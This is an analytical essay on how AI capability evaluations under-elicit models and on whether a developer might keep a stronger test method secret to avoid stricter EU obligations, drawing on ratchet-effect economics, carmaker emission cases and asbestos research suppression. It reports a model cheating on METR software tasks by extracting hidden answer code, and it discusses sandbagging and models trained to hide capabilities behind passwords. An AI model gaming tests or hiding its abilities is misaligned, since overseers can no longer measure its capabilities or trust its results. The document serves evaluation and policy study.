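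On one test of planning biological attacks, the ordinary model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the human experts. The evaluation method made less difference elsewhere. The fine-tuned model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, and it beat OpenAI's older o3 model on only one of the company's biology tests, by one point. Having many copies of the model vote on an answer did not improve the results.

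A model meets OpenAI's threshold for "High" biological capability if it would meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach this threshold. Better elicitation changed some scores dramatically but did not change the risk classification. OpenAI wanted to release the model, which is a reason to treat its conclusion with caution, but in tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, the fine-tuned version also performed at about the level of o3, which OpenAI had already classed as below High.

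Testing with human volunteers introduces another kind of under-elicitation. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little biology experience computer-based tasks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Those with access to AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Yet the models alone often did better than the volunteers using them, so the volunteers were not eliciting everything the models could do. A company that measured only what novices achieved would therefore underestimate what a user who knew how to work with the model could do.

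### Capabilities that a model hides

In all these studies, the model's true ability is unknown, so nobody can say how much each method missed. *The Elicitation Game*, a paper from the 2025 machine-learning conference ICML, avoids this problem by training models to hide a known capability unless the prompt contains a password. Some models had an ordinary password lock. Others had a new kind based on circuit-breaking, which disrupts the internal processing behind a capability. The new lock made the capability harder to recover.

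On multiple-choice questions, prompting without the password recovered the capability from both kinds of model, but activation steering, which alters a model's internal signals while it runs, did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered what the circuit-broken model could do. The paper recommends fine-tuning where possible, and its results suggest that combining techniques also helps.

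These models are artificial, and a capability that researchers lock away on purpose may behave differently from one that testers have failed to bring out. But the experiment shows that a model can fail with several reasonable prompts and still have the full capability. This also affects who can run an adequate test, because an outside evaluator who can only send prompts to a model may be unable to use the one technique that works.

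### When the scoring rule changes the result

A result can also change without new elicitation. In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

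METR's estimate depended on how it scored those attempts. When METR counted them as failures, its usual rule, the horizon was about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because little evidence remained on the longest tasks. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure. METR considered none of the three figures robust.

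More than one of these rules is defensible. A model that steals the answer has not shown that it can do the work, so its success shouldn't count towards a measure of software engineering. But finding a way around the test also takes skill, and that skill may be what testers want to measure in a cyber evaluation. A developer who chose a rule after seeing the results would have considerable freedom over the reported result.

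The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, but METR did not need to choose between them to conclude that the model did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It cited the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. Because the measurement was so uncertain, the risk judgment depended more on the developer's own evidence. OpenAI also had a right to review METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

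### Lower and upper bounds

A capability test gives a lower bound on what a model can do, because a model that fails a task may still be capable of it. The bound holds only under the conditions of the test. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit many answers and, in part of the experiment, told them whether each one was correct. When they counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks. A lower bound from a test that allows many answers therefore applies only to attackers who can also check their work and try again.

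A failure is especially uninformative when the model never reaches the part of the test that matters. In AISI's evaluation, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could not complete a simulated attack on industrial control systems. AISI explains that the model got stuck earlier, in the ordinary office network, so the failure revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

Wei and colleagues recommend that testers at least increase the number of attempts and steps until the score stops rising, which brings the result closer to an upper bound. But the score may stop rising because of the method's limits. Astra scored 34 points lower in the Standard harness at maximum reasoning effort than in the Provider Adapter with no reasoning effort, so raising one setting to its maximum can still fail to reveal most of the capability that a test missed.

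Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* explains when test results justify an upper bound on what attackers could achieve with a model. Developers cannot test every possible attacker, so they have a red team play the attacker's part. The team's best result is a reasonable upper bound if the team is at least as skilled and well resourced as the attackers and has access to the same published techniques. The developer must also rule out sandbagging, for instance by fine-tuning the model on similar tasks where a poor effort would earn a lower reward.

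Such a ceiling holds only until conditions change. If someone publishes a better harness, the developer has to test again, and retesting helps only while the model remains on the developer's own servers, where the developer can still restrict access. OpenAI's test of gpt-oss supports a ceiling on what well-funded attackers could do with the model using 2025 methods. It is much weaker evidence of what the whole research community might eventually do with weights that OpenAI cannot recall.

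Developer A's score of 22 is a valid lower bound, but A cannot honestly present it as an upper bound, because its own engineers have already exceeded it. The 46 could serve as an upper bound for attackers less capable than those engineers. A strong private method can also help a developer. If the model had scored only 30 with the harness, still below the high-risk tier, A would have much better evidence that ordinary safeguards are enough than the published method could provide.

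## Why a developer might keep a stronger method unpublished

The harness is a problem for Developer A only because its model scores below the high-risk tier with the published method and above it with the private one. A company in that position might reason as follows:

1. The legal standard follows published methods.
2. A's own paper would raise the standard, which would otherwise stay where it is.
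3. The higher standard would cost A more than A would gain from it.
4. Nobody will notice if A withholds the method.
5. The other benefits of publishing, such as a better reputation, are too small to make up the difference.

Because each premise can be partly true, the argument can show how strong the developer's incentive is, but it cannot prove that the developer would act on it.

### The ratchet effect

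Economists have studied similar reasoning in planned economies. *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* describes how a factory that met or exceeded its plan received a higher target for later years, which gave its manager less reason to make an effort that year. Economists call this lost incentive the ratchet effect. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, modelled the manager's decision as a trade-off between higher rewards this year and higher targets later.

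The planner could avoid the problem by promising never to raise the target, but such promises are hard to keep. *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) therefore studies a planner who cannot make them. The planner deals with one firm over two periods, and only the firm knows whether its productivity is high or low. In the first period the planner offers a payment scheme and sees how much the firm produces. The planner then revises its estimate of the firm's productivity and offers a new scheme for the second period.

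The planner has to cover a low-productivity firm's high costs to keep it operating. A high-productivity firm on the same scheme makes a profit, which the planner would take away if it knew the firm was productive. The productive firm therefore has a reason to produce less in the first period and pass for an unproductive one. The planner can still get the firm to reveal its productivity, but only by offering a first-period scheme that would be too generous if there were no second period.

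Developer A resembles the productive firm because it knows more than the AI Office about what testing can reveal. If A published its paper, the office would learn from it and could then expect more. The office might offer something like the generous first-period scheme by letting a developer that publishes a stronger test keep its ordinary safeguards for a few months. But if the new test showed that a model was dangerous, the model would stay less protected during those months.

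The firm loses payment for the goods it doesn't produce, whereas A can build the harness and learn from it, losing only the benefits of publishing if it keeps the method private. This suggests that the ratchet effect could be stronger for evaluation methods than for factory output.

The evidence from workplaces is mixed, though. In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011) found experimentally that workers on performance pay held back a good deal when there was no competition in the labour market, but hardly at all when there was. *The Ratchet Effect*, a study of senior managers based on nine annual surveys from 2011 to 2019, points further against the theory. Managers who performed well tended to find their next target easier, more so where long-term commitments were more credible.

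Neither result applies neatly to AI regulation. A cannot take its model to a competing AI Office, so it lacks the kind of competition that helped the workers. The survey result about commitments may be more useful, since it fits the theory that people hold back when they expect good work to count against them. The Code doesn't assure developers that good work won't count against them, and one of its provisions does nearly the opposite.

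### When a better test reopens an old assessment

Measure 7.6 of the Code requires signatories to update a model's safety report, called the Model Report, if they have reasonable grounds to believe that their justification for accepting the model's risks has been materially undermined. Samwald and colleagues give five examples of such grounds. The fifth covers developments that materially improve the state of the art in evaluation methods, undermine the external validity of earlier tests (how well their results predict behaviour outside the test), or otherwise suggest that the assessment is materially inaccurate.

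An update requires a full risk assessment, although the signatory need not repeat the parts that are still appropriate. A would retest the model with the better method, get a score of 46, and then have to decide whether the risk was still acceptable. If it was not, A would have to take measures such as adding safeguards, restricting access or withdrawing the model, and then assess the risk again.

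Not every new technique has this effect. A harness that raised the score from 22 to 24 would leave A's justification intact, because the tier starts at 40. The duty also has no fixed deadline. Signatories should finish the update within a "reasonable amount of time" after learning of the grounds for it, and the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations alone. Signatories also have a regular six-monthly update for their most capable models, but they can skip it if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed. A better test changes none of these, so it would matter mainly through the fifth example.

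Publishing the harness could therefore require A to reassess a model it is already selling. Waiting until after a release to publish would only postpone the work. Other signatories would also have to reassess their models if the harness undermined their assessments, and A would have to do the same if somebody else published such a method.

The last part of the fifth example is awkward for A because it doesn't mention publication. A's private score of 46 is evidence that an assessment based on 22 is materially inaccurate. The Model Report must also describe the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the company's justification would no longer hold. An honest entry from A would include a harness that raises the score above 40 as one of those conditions, and A knows that such a harness exists.

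The best objection to the first premise is that if A has signed the Code, its duties already depend partly on what it knows, so keeping quiet does not remove them. But an official reading A's report has to judge it with the knowledge available to officials. If every public method gives a score near 22, the report will look sound. The standard A has to meet in practice may therefore depend more on what has been published than the Code's written standard does.

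Publication might also raise the standard less than A fears. Carnegie Mellon University describes a model of environmental regulation in which a stricter standard becomes more likely as more firms can meet it. If the AI Office reasoned this way, it would not require a harness that only A could afford to run soon after A published it. A cheap harness that any competent team could copy from the paper would spread much faster, so A has more reason to worry about publishing cheap methods than expensive ones.

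### Outside publishers

The second premise is the weakest of the five, because A is not the only organisation looking for better tests. The UK AI Security Institute, METR, academic researchers and rival developers all publish evaluation methods or results. If one of them publishes a method that is as good as A's, A will have gained only some time by keeping its own secret, and someone else will get the credit.

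Under the Code, a provider must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of its model on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as no more dangerous than an older one that has passed an assessment. According to Samwald and colleagues, the provider may not retaliate against evaluators for publishing their findings if they follow certain rules. It also cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases such as a finding that would itself materially increase the risk. An evaluator could therefore discover a technique like A's while testing A's own model, and A could do little to prevent its publication.

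How long a method stays secret depends heavily on how many other groups could find it, and that number differs from one method to another. Suppose each capable outside group has a 5% chance each month of publishing an equivalent method, independently of the others. The secret then has about a 74% chance of lasting six months if there is one such group (0.95⁶), and about a 21% chance if there are five (0.95³⁰). The 5% figure is invented, and real groups' chances are not independent because they read one another's work.

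Almost anyone can try a new prompt, but far fewer groups can fine-tune a leading company's model, pay for thousands of long attempts or obtain sensitive biological data. Yet fine-tuning is sometimes the only technique that reveals a capability, as it was for some of the password-locked models. Outsiders may also publish the general idea of a method without showing how much it improves the performance of A's model, and A could then claim that the improvement is too small to require a new assessment.

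Rivals' behavior is harder to predict. A competitor whose model is also just below a threshold has the same reason as A to stay silent, and several companies might keep the same method secret without discussing it. One of them would publish as soon as it could gain by doing so.

Even a short delay can benefit A. If A replaces its models once a year, keeping a method secret for six months covers half of a model's commercial life. Publication by outsiders therefore limits what A can gain from secrecy, but it fully defeats the second premise only if outsiders are likely to publish soon.

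### What a higher standard would cost A and its rivals

The third premise assumes that a higher standard hurts A more than it helps. Economic models of pollution rules give some reasons to believe this and some to doubt it.

*Strategic responses to automobile emissions control* (Yao, 1988) analyses rules meant to force an industry to develop cleaner technology. According to Puller's summary in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards* (2006), the regulator in Yao's model cannot commit to a standard in advance and doesn't know how much the industry could achieve. The industry decides collectively how much to invest in research, and it has an incentive to invest too little.

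In Puller's own model, the firms compete. The regulator announces a standard, the firms do research to make compliance cheaper, the regulator revises the standard based on the results, and the firms then sell their products. A firm that innovates lowers its own compliance costs and may also raise its rivals' costs, because the regulator responds with a stricter standard. But the innovator must also meet the stricter standard, rivals may copy its technology, and research costs money.

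In Puller's numerical example, a monopolist chooses an innovation level of 0.12 if the regulator can commit to a standard and does not innovate if the regulator cannot. With two competing firms, the lack of commitment lowers the level only from 0.10 to 0.08. Neither firm can safely hold back, because the other might innovate and leave it to meet a strict standard with expensive technology. When one firm has moderately higher compliance costs, the lower-cost firm can innovate more when the regulator cannot commit than when it can, since tougher regulation may drive its rival out of the market.

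This incentive disappears if rivals can copy enough of the innovation. When 60% of each firm's technology spills over to the other, innovation drops to 0.02, and at 80% it reaches zero. Puller warns that the results are sensitive to the equations and numbers chosen, so the direction of these effects is more informative than their size.

Puller also describes two companies that seem to have used innovation against competitors. DuPont spent more than $400 million on replacements for CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, and supported international limits on CFCs while smaller manufacturers were far behind. In 1991, the oil company Unocal showed California officials that certain changes to gasoline could cut emissions fairly cheaply, but did not tell them it was seeking patents. The officials adopted rules that overlapped with its patent claims, and courts later allowed Unocal to collect 5.75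 cents a gallon from refiners that infringed its patent.

Unlike DuPont and Unocal, which had found ways to comply with a stricter rule, A has found a way to show that its model is more dangerous than it looked, which makes compliance more expensive for A. Better tests bring A no savings to offset the ratchet effect, so it has a stronger reason to hold back than the firms in Puller's model.

A could still benefit from publishing the harness if doing so hurt its rivals more. Suppose a competitor's model rises from 20 to 43 when tested with the harness, so that both companies need stronger safeguards. If A had already developed good ones and the competitor had not, A might win customers while the competitor caught up. A would not need to keep the harness to itself, because its advantage would come from the safeguards. But if the competitor's model rises only from 12 to 30, it stays below the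 tier and publication burdens A alone. The third premise is therefore most convincing for a company whose model is well ahead of the others and whose safeguards are no better than theirs.

Theory can also overstate how much firms hold back. Kleit (1988), in *Enforcing Time Inconsistent Government Regulations*, points out that American carmakers in the 1970s complained and won some delays but eventually installed pollution controls. This contradicts the argument that a firm should invest nothing in meeting a future standard because the government will relax it once compliance becomes too expensive. Kleit argues that firms invest because they cannot be sure of relief, since the agency in charge and its supporters in Congress want the rule enforced. In his model, a firm makes the socially best early investment if it is certain of enforcement and none if it is certain of relief.

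A faces similar uncertainty about the AI Office, whose enforcement powers are only a few months old. A cautious company might use the better test because it cannot predict how the office would react if it later learned of that test. But Kleit's firms know the standard and must guess whether it will be enforced, while A can also keep the regulator from learning that a stricter standard is possible.

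### Secrecy and reputation

The fourth premise is doubtful because signatories must give the AI Office all evaluation results relevant to understanding a model's risks and explain how they elicited the model's capabilities. They can redact this information only where national security law requires it. A's engineers also know about the harness, and one of them might tell the office. Still, the office cannot easily notice that a result is missing from a report, especially if it has never heard of the method.

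Publishing also has benefits, which count against the fifth premise. Researchers like to publish, and a company known for careful testing may find it easier to hire them and to win the trust of officials. But A can get some of these benefits by publishing its work on tests that don't affect any threshold, while keeping the cyber harness secret. The fifth premise therefore depends on how much extra credit this one paper would bring.

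### Developer A's four options

All these considerations can be put into a rough calculation. A is about to release the new model and expects to sell it for 12 months. It has four options:

- publish the harness now and accept the result of 46;
- publish it six months after the release;
- test with it privately, tell only the AI Office, and add the safeguards;
- leave it unused and report 22.

These invented figures, in millions of euros, show how the decision works. Stronger safeguards cost A 5 a month, including lost sales. If the office discovers that A knew about the 46 and reported only 22, A loses 200 through fines, restrictions and damage to its reputation. The chance of this is 1% for each month of concealment, so the expected loss is 2 a month. Publishing is worth 20 to A now, or 12 after six months, when the method is less new. For simplicity, A adds the safeguards as soon as the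 method becomes public.

| Option | Safeguards | Expected loss from discovery | Benefit of publishing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | −60 | 0 | +20 | −40 |
| Publish after six months | −30 | −12 | +12 | −30 |
| Use privately and tell the office | −60 | 0 | 0 | −60 |
| Do not use | 0 | −24 | 0 | −24 |

With these figures, A does best by leaving the harness unused, though a signatory that did this would probably breach the Code. Telling the office in confidence is the worst option for A, because A pays for the safeguards and gets no public credit while its competitors continue to test their models with the weaker method.

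The next table changes one assumption at a time, with the best option in bold.

| Change | Publish now | Publish after six months | Use privately and tell the office | Do not use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of discovery rises to 2% a month | **−40** | −42 | −60 | −48 |
| Safeguards cost 3 a month | **−16** | −18 | −36 | −24 |
| Benefits of publishing double | −20 | **−18** | −60 | −24 |
| Publishing wins A 2 a month from rivals | **−16** | −18 | −60 | −24 |
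| An outsider publishes after four months | **−40** | −48 | −60 | −48 |
| An outsider publishes after eight months | −40 | **−30** | −60 | −36 |
| Exclusive use in a product earns A 40 | −40 | −30 | **−20** | −24 |
| The harness gives only 30, below the tier | **+20** | +12 | 0 | 0 |

Fairly small changes are enough to make A publish, but two of them make it wait until after the release. If the benefits of publishing double, A can still collect most of the credit by waiting, and it avoids six months of safeguards. If an outsider is expected to publish after eight months, A wants to publish first but can do so after the release. A policy that rewards developers for publishing could therefore lead them to publish more methods, but not in time for the next release.

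The expected loss from discovery is the chance of discovery multiplied by the size of the loss, so doubling the loss to 400 would change A's decision just as doubling the chance does. The size of the loss depends partly on how the law defines the state of the art. A would have more to lose if the law clearly required it to use the best method it knew. If the law considered only published methods, A might risk little more than embarrassment.

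The calculation leaves out the harm that the model might do. If selling the model with ordinary safeguards for a year added a 1% chance of a €3 billion liability, the expected cost of leaving the harness unused would rise by €30 million, from €24 million to €54 million. Waiting six months would cost €45 million, and publishing now would be the best option at €40 million. A company that took its own score of 46 seriously would have to include a liability of this kind. It might also refuse to sell a model that it knew to be dangerous, for reasons that do not depend on expected costs.

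### Evidence of the motive

None of the company reports, outside evaluations or legal analyses discussed above documents an AI developer withholding an evaluation method to keep the legal standard low. The argument that a developer might do so rests on incentives and on comparisons with other industries. The lack of direct evidence is a reason not to accuse any particular company, but it is only weak evidence that the practice does not occur, because a successful case would leave few public traces.

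Developers sometimes publish stronger methods, as OpenAI did with its memory settings for ARC-AGI-3 and its fine-tuning of gpt-oss. Neither case contradicts the argument, because the higher puzzle score made the product look better and the fine-tuned model stayed below OpenAI's threshold for high biological risk. A more revealing case would be a developer publishing, just before a release, a new method that moved its own model into a higher tier.

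Researchers could also look for a pattern across many releases. If companies hold methods back for strategic reasons, papers on stronger tests should tend to appear after launches, and mostly when the results leave the company's own models below a threshold. Timing alone would be weak evidence, because evaluation staff are busy before a launch and may have time to write only afterwards. A tendency to publish only results below the threshold would be stronger evidence, but outsiders cannot measure it without knowing about the papers that companies decided not to write.

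Evidence of motive can take years to emerge. Unocal presented its gasoline research to the Californian officials in 1991. The US Federal Trade Commission filed its complaint in 2003. According to Puller, the commission alleged that people at Unocal had discussed internally how the research could lead the officials to adopt a rule matching the company's patents.

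## What carmakers and asbestos producers did under similar standards

Unocal acted alone in influencing California's gasoline rule. Other companies have faced accusations of jointly holding back technology, including the largest American carmakers in 1969 and three German car groups in 2021. For years, asbestos producers decided what the scientists they paid could publish. The strength of the evidence varies widely between these cases, because the American carmakers never admitted anything, the German groups did, and the asbestos producers left letters as evidence.

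### California's certified devices and the smog case

In 1960 California passed a law that tied its pollution rules to the progress of technology. A new state board would test devices for cleaning car exhaust. Carmakers would not have to install such equipment on new cars sold in the state until about a year after the board had certified at least two devices.

The carmakers were the obvious companies to develop the devices, but they had a reason not to, since they would have to fit them to every car. Independent part makers had the opposite incentive, because a mandate would create a market for their products. In June 1964 the board certified four devices, all from outside the car industry. Arvin had developed one with Universal Oil Products, and Walker Manufacturing another with American Cyanamid. That meant the mandate would apply to 1966 models.

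The carmakers had been telling California that they could be ready for the 1967 models. Within months of the certifications, they announced they could meet the earlier date with their own systems, and the part makers lost most of the market they had expected. The timing looks suspicious, though a company under pressure can also speed up honestly by spending more or accepting a less polished design.

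In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. According to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970), the department accused them of conspiring to eliminate competition in developing and installing pollution controls and in buying other people's patents on them. It alleged, among other things, that they had agreed to try to delay exhaust controls in California until the 1967 models. Time's *Autos* reported that the department traced the delays to 1953 and named seven smaller manufacturers as co-conspirators without suing them.

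A 1955 agreement let the carmakers use one another's pollution-control patents without paying royalties. A company that invented a good device had to share it with its rivals for free, so it had little reason to invent one. In Puller's model of competing firms, companies likewise stop innovating when most of their innovation spills over to rivals. But sharing patents can spread a new device faster, and Time noted that the federal government had encouraged the carmakers to work together on the problem.

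No court decided whether the companies had conspired. A grand jury investigated for 18 months but did not indict anyone. The civil suit then ended in a consent decree, a court order that both sides had negotiated. Several states, counties and cities wanted the decree to include an admission of liability, which would have helped them claim triple damages. The companies refused to settle on that condition, and in October 1969 the judge approved the decree without an admission. The Supreme Court affirmed his judgment the following March.

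*United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (Environmental Law Reporter, 1982) reports that the decree barred the companies from sharing confidential information about emission-control technology or conspiring to present a united front to regulators. The later private lawsuits did not establish what had happened either. In *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1973), the plaintiffs conceded that they were not trying to prove any specific delay and that the case did not involve a conspiracy to stop outside companies from making devices. The smog case is therefore good evidence that California's rule gave carmakers a reason to delay, but much weaker evidence that they agreed to do so.

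### The agreement on AdBlue tanks

The European Commission had stronger evidence, because one of the companies confessed. The case concerned AdBlue, a urea solution that many diesel cars inject into their exhaust to turn nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. Up to a point, more AdBlue makes the exhaust cleaner, but it also empties the tank sooner, so the manufacturer has to fit a larger tank or ask drivers to refill more often.

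A car's tank size and range between refills show roughly how much AdBlue it uses. Suppose competing carmakers agree on a 16-litre tank that lasts 16,000 kilometres. Each car can then use an average of one litre per 1,000 kilometres. A carmaker that wanted to use two litres over that distance for a cleaner exhaust would have to break the agreement by fitting a larger tank or accepting a shorter range.

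BMW, Daimler and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, coordinated these two figures from June 2009 to October 2014. They also exchanged information about expected AdBlue consumption, according to the European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021), a letter from the head of its competition department. EU law already set numerical limits on nitrogen oxides, and the companies coordinated on how far they would reduce emissions below those limits. The Commission concluded, in a passage quoted by DieselNet, that they had "removed the uncertainty" about how far each would go. Each company therefore had less reason to worry that a rival would sell a much cleaner car.

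Article 101 of the EU's main treaty expressly prohibits agreements that limit technical development. The Commission treated the carmakers' agreement as an infringement "by object", meaning that it was harmful enough by nature that the Commission did not have to prove its effects. According to BimmerLife (2021), Volkswagen protested that the companies had never implemented what they discussed and that no customer had been harmed, while BMW complained that the case was "uncharted territory" for competition law. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Uncharted legal territory* (2021) explains that Volkswagen's objection did not matter legally, because an infringement by object does not require implementation.

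The fines totaled about €875 million, of which Volkswagen's share was €502 million and BMW's roughly €373 million, according to La Prensa Latina's *EU fines BMW and Volkswagen 875 million euros for breaching antitrust rules*. Daimler avoided a fine of around €727 million by revealing the cartel, according to Autovista24's *Emissions-cartel manufacturers fined by European Commission*. The Commission took 10% off the other companies' fines because they admitted liability. It also applied a 20% reduction, reported in Kramer Levin's *Car Emissions Case*, because it had never before punished a cartel solely for restricting technical development. It had investigated a second technology but dropped that part for lack of evidence, as the law firm Ashurst notes.

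The competition department objected to only some of the carmakers' cooperation. Its letter listed eight kinds that it saw no reason to pursue. The companies had developed a common software platform for dosing AdBlue, for example, but each decided how to set it up for its own cars. They had agreed on minimum quality requirements for parts, which each could exceed. The department also accepted a common position on future emissions laws, provided that the companies did not use those discussions to coordinate their market conduct. This was more lenient than the American decree of 1969, which restricted joint positions towards regulators.

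### Asbestos experiments at the Saranac Laboratory

In the 1930s and 1940s, asbestos producers paid the Saranac Laboratory in New York State to study how asbestos dust affected animals. In 1943 its director, Leroy Gardner, reported to Johns-Manville, a leading American producer, that 81.8% of the mice that had inhaled the dust had cancer, but he did not publish this result. Gerrit Schepers, who later directed the laboratory, explains in *Chronology of Asbestos Cancer Discoveries* (1995) that Gardner worked for industrial sponsors and did not have their permission to publish.

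Gardner died in 1946, and two years later the sponsors discussed a report on his experiments. In a confidential letter, *Saranac Laboratory Report on Asbestos Dust Experiments* (1948), an executive at the asbestos company Keasbey & Mattison told Johns-Manville's lawyer, Vandiver Brown, that the report belonged to those who had paid for the work. He considered the tumour experiments inconclusive and wanted the entire paragraph headed "Neoplasm" (tumour) deleted. In 1951 Gardner's successor published a shortened account of the research, which did not mention the mouse cancers.

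The executive may have sincerely thought the results inconclusive. Decades later, another researcher, Philip Enterline, argued that the mouse tumours had been benign. Schepers wrote his article in reply, using Gardner's handwritten notes. Gardner had wanted to repeat the work with mice that were resistant to cancer. When the laboratory did this in the early 1950s, the exposed mice had 5.7 times the tumour risk of the unexposed ones. Even if the first results were uncertain, the sponsors could have published them with a warning. Because the sponsors deleted them instead, other scientists could not check or build on them.

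Schepers also recalled visiting the laboratory in 1949 and finding Gardner's mouse slides and the files of 11 Quebec asbestos workers who had developed cancer. He mentioned both to asbestos company doctors in Canada, who told him they hadn't known about either. By the time he returned, the mouse slides had disappeared from the files, and Brown later asked him to withdraw the thesis reporting what he had seen. Schepers wrote this account about 45 years later, while defending a laboratory he had once run. The 1948 letter is better evidence because its author had no reason to expect a court to read it.

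Lawsuits eventually uncovered such documents. A 1978 news report, reproduced by Common Dreams (2024), describes letters and files from Johns-Manville and Raybestos-Manhattan going back to 1934. They indicated that the sponsors' executives could tone down or remove references to disease in the studies. Both companies denied suppressing information.

### The state-of-the-art defence in court

When sick workers sued, the asbestos producers replied that they could not have warned of a danger that science had not yet discovered. American lawyers call this the state-of-the-art defence, and EU product liability law has a similar one that depends on what knowledge was accessible.

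Clarence Borel installed insulation in Texas from 1936 until 1969, when asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, disabled him. He also developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, and died before his case reached trial. The manufacturers argued that nobody could have foreseen the danger to insulation workers until about 1968. One expert testified that "dozens and dozens" of articles on asbestos and its effects had appeared before 1935. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the jury's verdict against the manufacturers in *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973).

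The court held manufacturers to the knowledge and skill of an expert. They had to keep up with scientific research and test their own products, doing more research where the danger was greater. They could not wait for others to warn of a danger. According to the evidence at trial, none of the defendants had tested how its insulation affected the workers who used it.

The case also included an example of a weak test. In 1945, researchers surveyed insulation workers in Navy shipyards, found only three cases of asbestosis and concluded that the work was relatively safe. But 95% of the men had been in the trade for less than ten years, and asbestosis usually takes ten to 25 years or more to show. Like an under-elicited capability evaluation, the survey mostly examined subjects in whom it could not yet have detected what it was looking for. A 1965 study of 1,522 members of an insulation workers'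 union found signs of the disease in almost half of them, and in more than 90% of those with over 40 years' experience. The manufacturers still relied on the 1945 survey in court, although its report had cautioned that years of heavy exposure would have produced many more cases.

*Borel* kept the defence in principle, because manufacturers had to warn only about dangers they could reasonably have foreseen. In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp* (1982), the New Jersey Supreme Court refused to let the companies use the defence, even though it assumed for the sake of argument that the danger had been undiscoverable when they sold the asbestos.

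They gave three main reasons. First, the companies and their customers should bear the cost of dangerous products, because the victims had done nothing wrong. Second, juries would struggle to decide what scientists could have discovered in a particular year. Third, the companies had treated the state of the art as outside their control, but it was "partly determined by how much industry invests in safety research", so a company that did too little research would be helping to create its own excuse.

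The companies objected that no rule can encourage anyone to find an undiscoverable danger. This is true when no amount of research could have revealed the danger, but a company cannot know in advance which dangers are like that, and more research makes some dangers discoverable. The stronger objection is that the rule is unfair, because even a company that had done everything possible would have to pay.

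The court that decided *Beshada* limited the ruling to its own circumstances two years later, in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories*, and allowed a drug manufacturer to argue that a danger had been unknown. The manufacturer had to prove this because it was better placed to know what information had been available. The California Supreme Court also allowed state-of-the-art evidence in failure-to-warn cases, in *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp.* (1991).

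Some producers could win on the facts once the defence that *Beshada* had removed was restored. Schachtman Law's *Tort Law's Sleight of Hand*, a blog critical of the ruling, describes a New Jersey plaintiff who gave up the benefit of *Beshada* in order to seek punitive damages, which punish a defendant on top of compensating the victim. The jury found for the manufacturer. But in *Fischer v. Johns-Manville*, the New Jersey Supreme Court upheld punitive damages against Johns-Manville, which had already filed for bankruptcy in August 1982, the month after *Beshada*.

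### Comparing Developer A with the carmakers

Both car cases depended on an agreement, because the laws involved prohibit companies from conspiring with one another. Developer A decides on its own to keep its harness secret. Even if three developers discovered the same harness and each said nothing, their silence alone would not be an agreement.

The AdBlue decision would become relevant if those developers agreed not to test with more than 10 million tokens. They could then be breaking competition law even if one of them secretly used more. Agreeing on a minimum of 10 million tokens, which anyone could exceed, would look more like the shared requirements for car parts that the Commission's competition department did not act against.

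Even if AI developers agreed to limit testing, competition law might not apply as clearly as it did to the carmakers. The Commission treated refill range and cleaner exhaust as features on which carmakers compete for customers. Few people choose an AI model because its developer allowed many attempts in a cyber test. A competition authority would probably have to argue that thorough testing leads to safer models and that customers care about safety, which is plausible for banks and hospitals but harder to show for the whole market.

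No carmaker could have held back alone for long, because any rival could have sold a cleaner car. A can hold back alone until someone else finds or publishes an equivalent harness. A's conduct is also harder to detect. Daimler could report the AdBlue agreement because it had taken part in it, but no competitor knows enough about A's harness to report A.

California's rule is closer to Article 55 than the EU's emission limits are, because the companies' obligations depended on what someone had shown to be possible. Outside part makers were able to raise the standard even though the carmakers had not. But the part makers hoped to sell their devices, whereas a research group that publishes a better test usually gains only credit. They could also buy an ordinary car and experiment on it, while an outside evaluator may need A's permission to fine-tune A's model.

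The American remedy would be a bad model for AI evaluation. The decree barred the carmakers from sharing confidential technology in order to make them compete. A similar ban on AI developers would prevent A from telling its rivals about the harness in confidence, even though sharing it would lead to better tests of their models too.

### Comparing Developer A with the asbestos producers

The asbestos producers withheld evidence of harm, but other laboratories already knew how to expose mice to dust and lacked only the results from Saranac. A is withholding the method needed to find such evidence. If A published its score of 46 but kept the harness secret, it would be more open about its results than Gardner's sponsors were about those of his mouse experiments, but other developers would still lack the method.

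Other researchers could probably find an equivalent method much sooner than scientists could repeat the asbestos research. One of Gardner's experiments ran from 1936 to 1942, and some of its guinea pigs inhaled dust for up to 34 months. Wei and colleagues improved a small model's hacking results with eight hours of computing, although they used simple techniques and an open model. Even if rediscovering a method took a year, that would be far quicker than an animal study lasting several years, although developer A might replace its model within that year.

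Outside researchers also have more freedom to publish now than Gardner did. He needed his sponsors' permission, while the Code generally allows independent evaluators to publish their findings after a limited delay. But A can ordinarily forbid its own staff to publish confidential work, and they include the engineers who built its harness and know the most about it.

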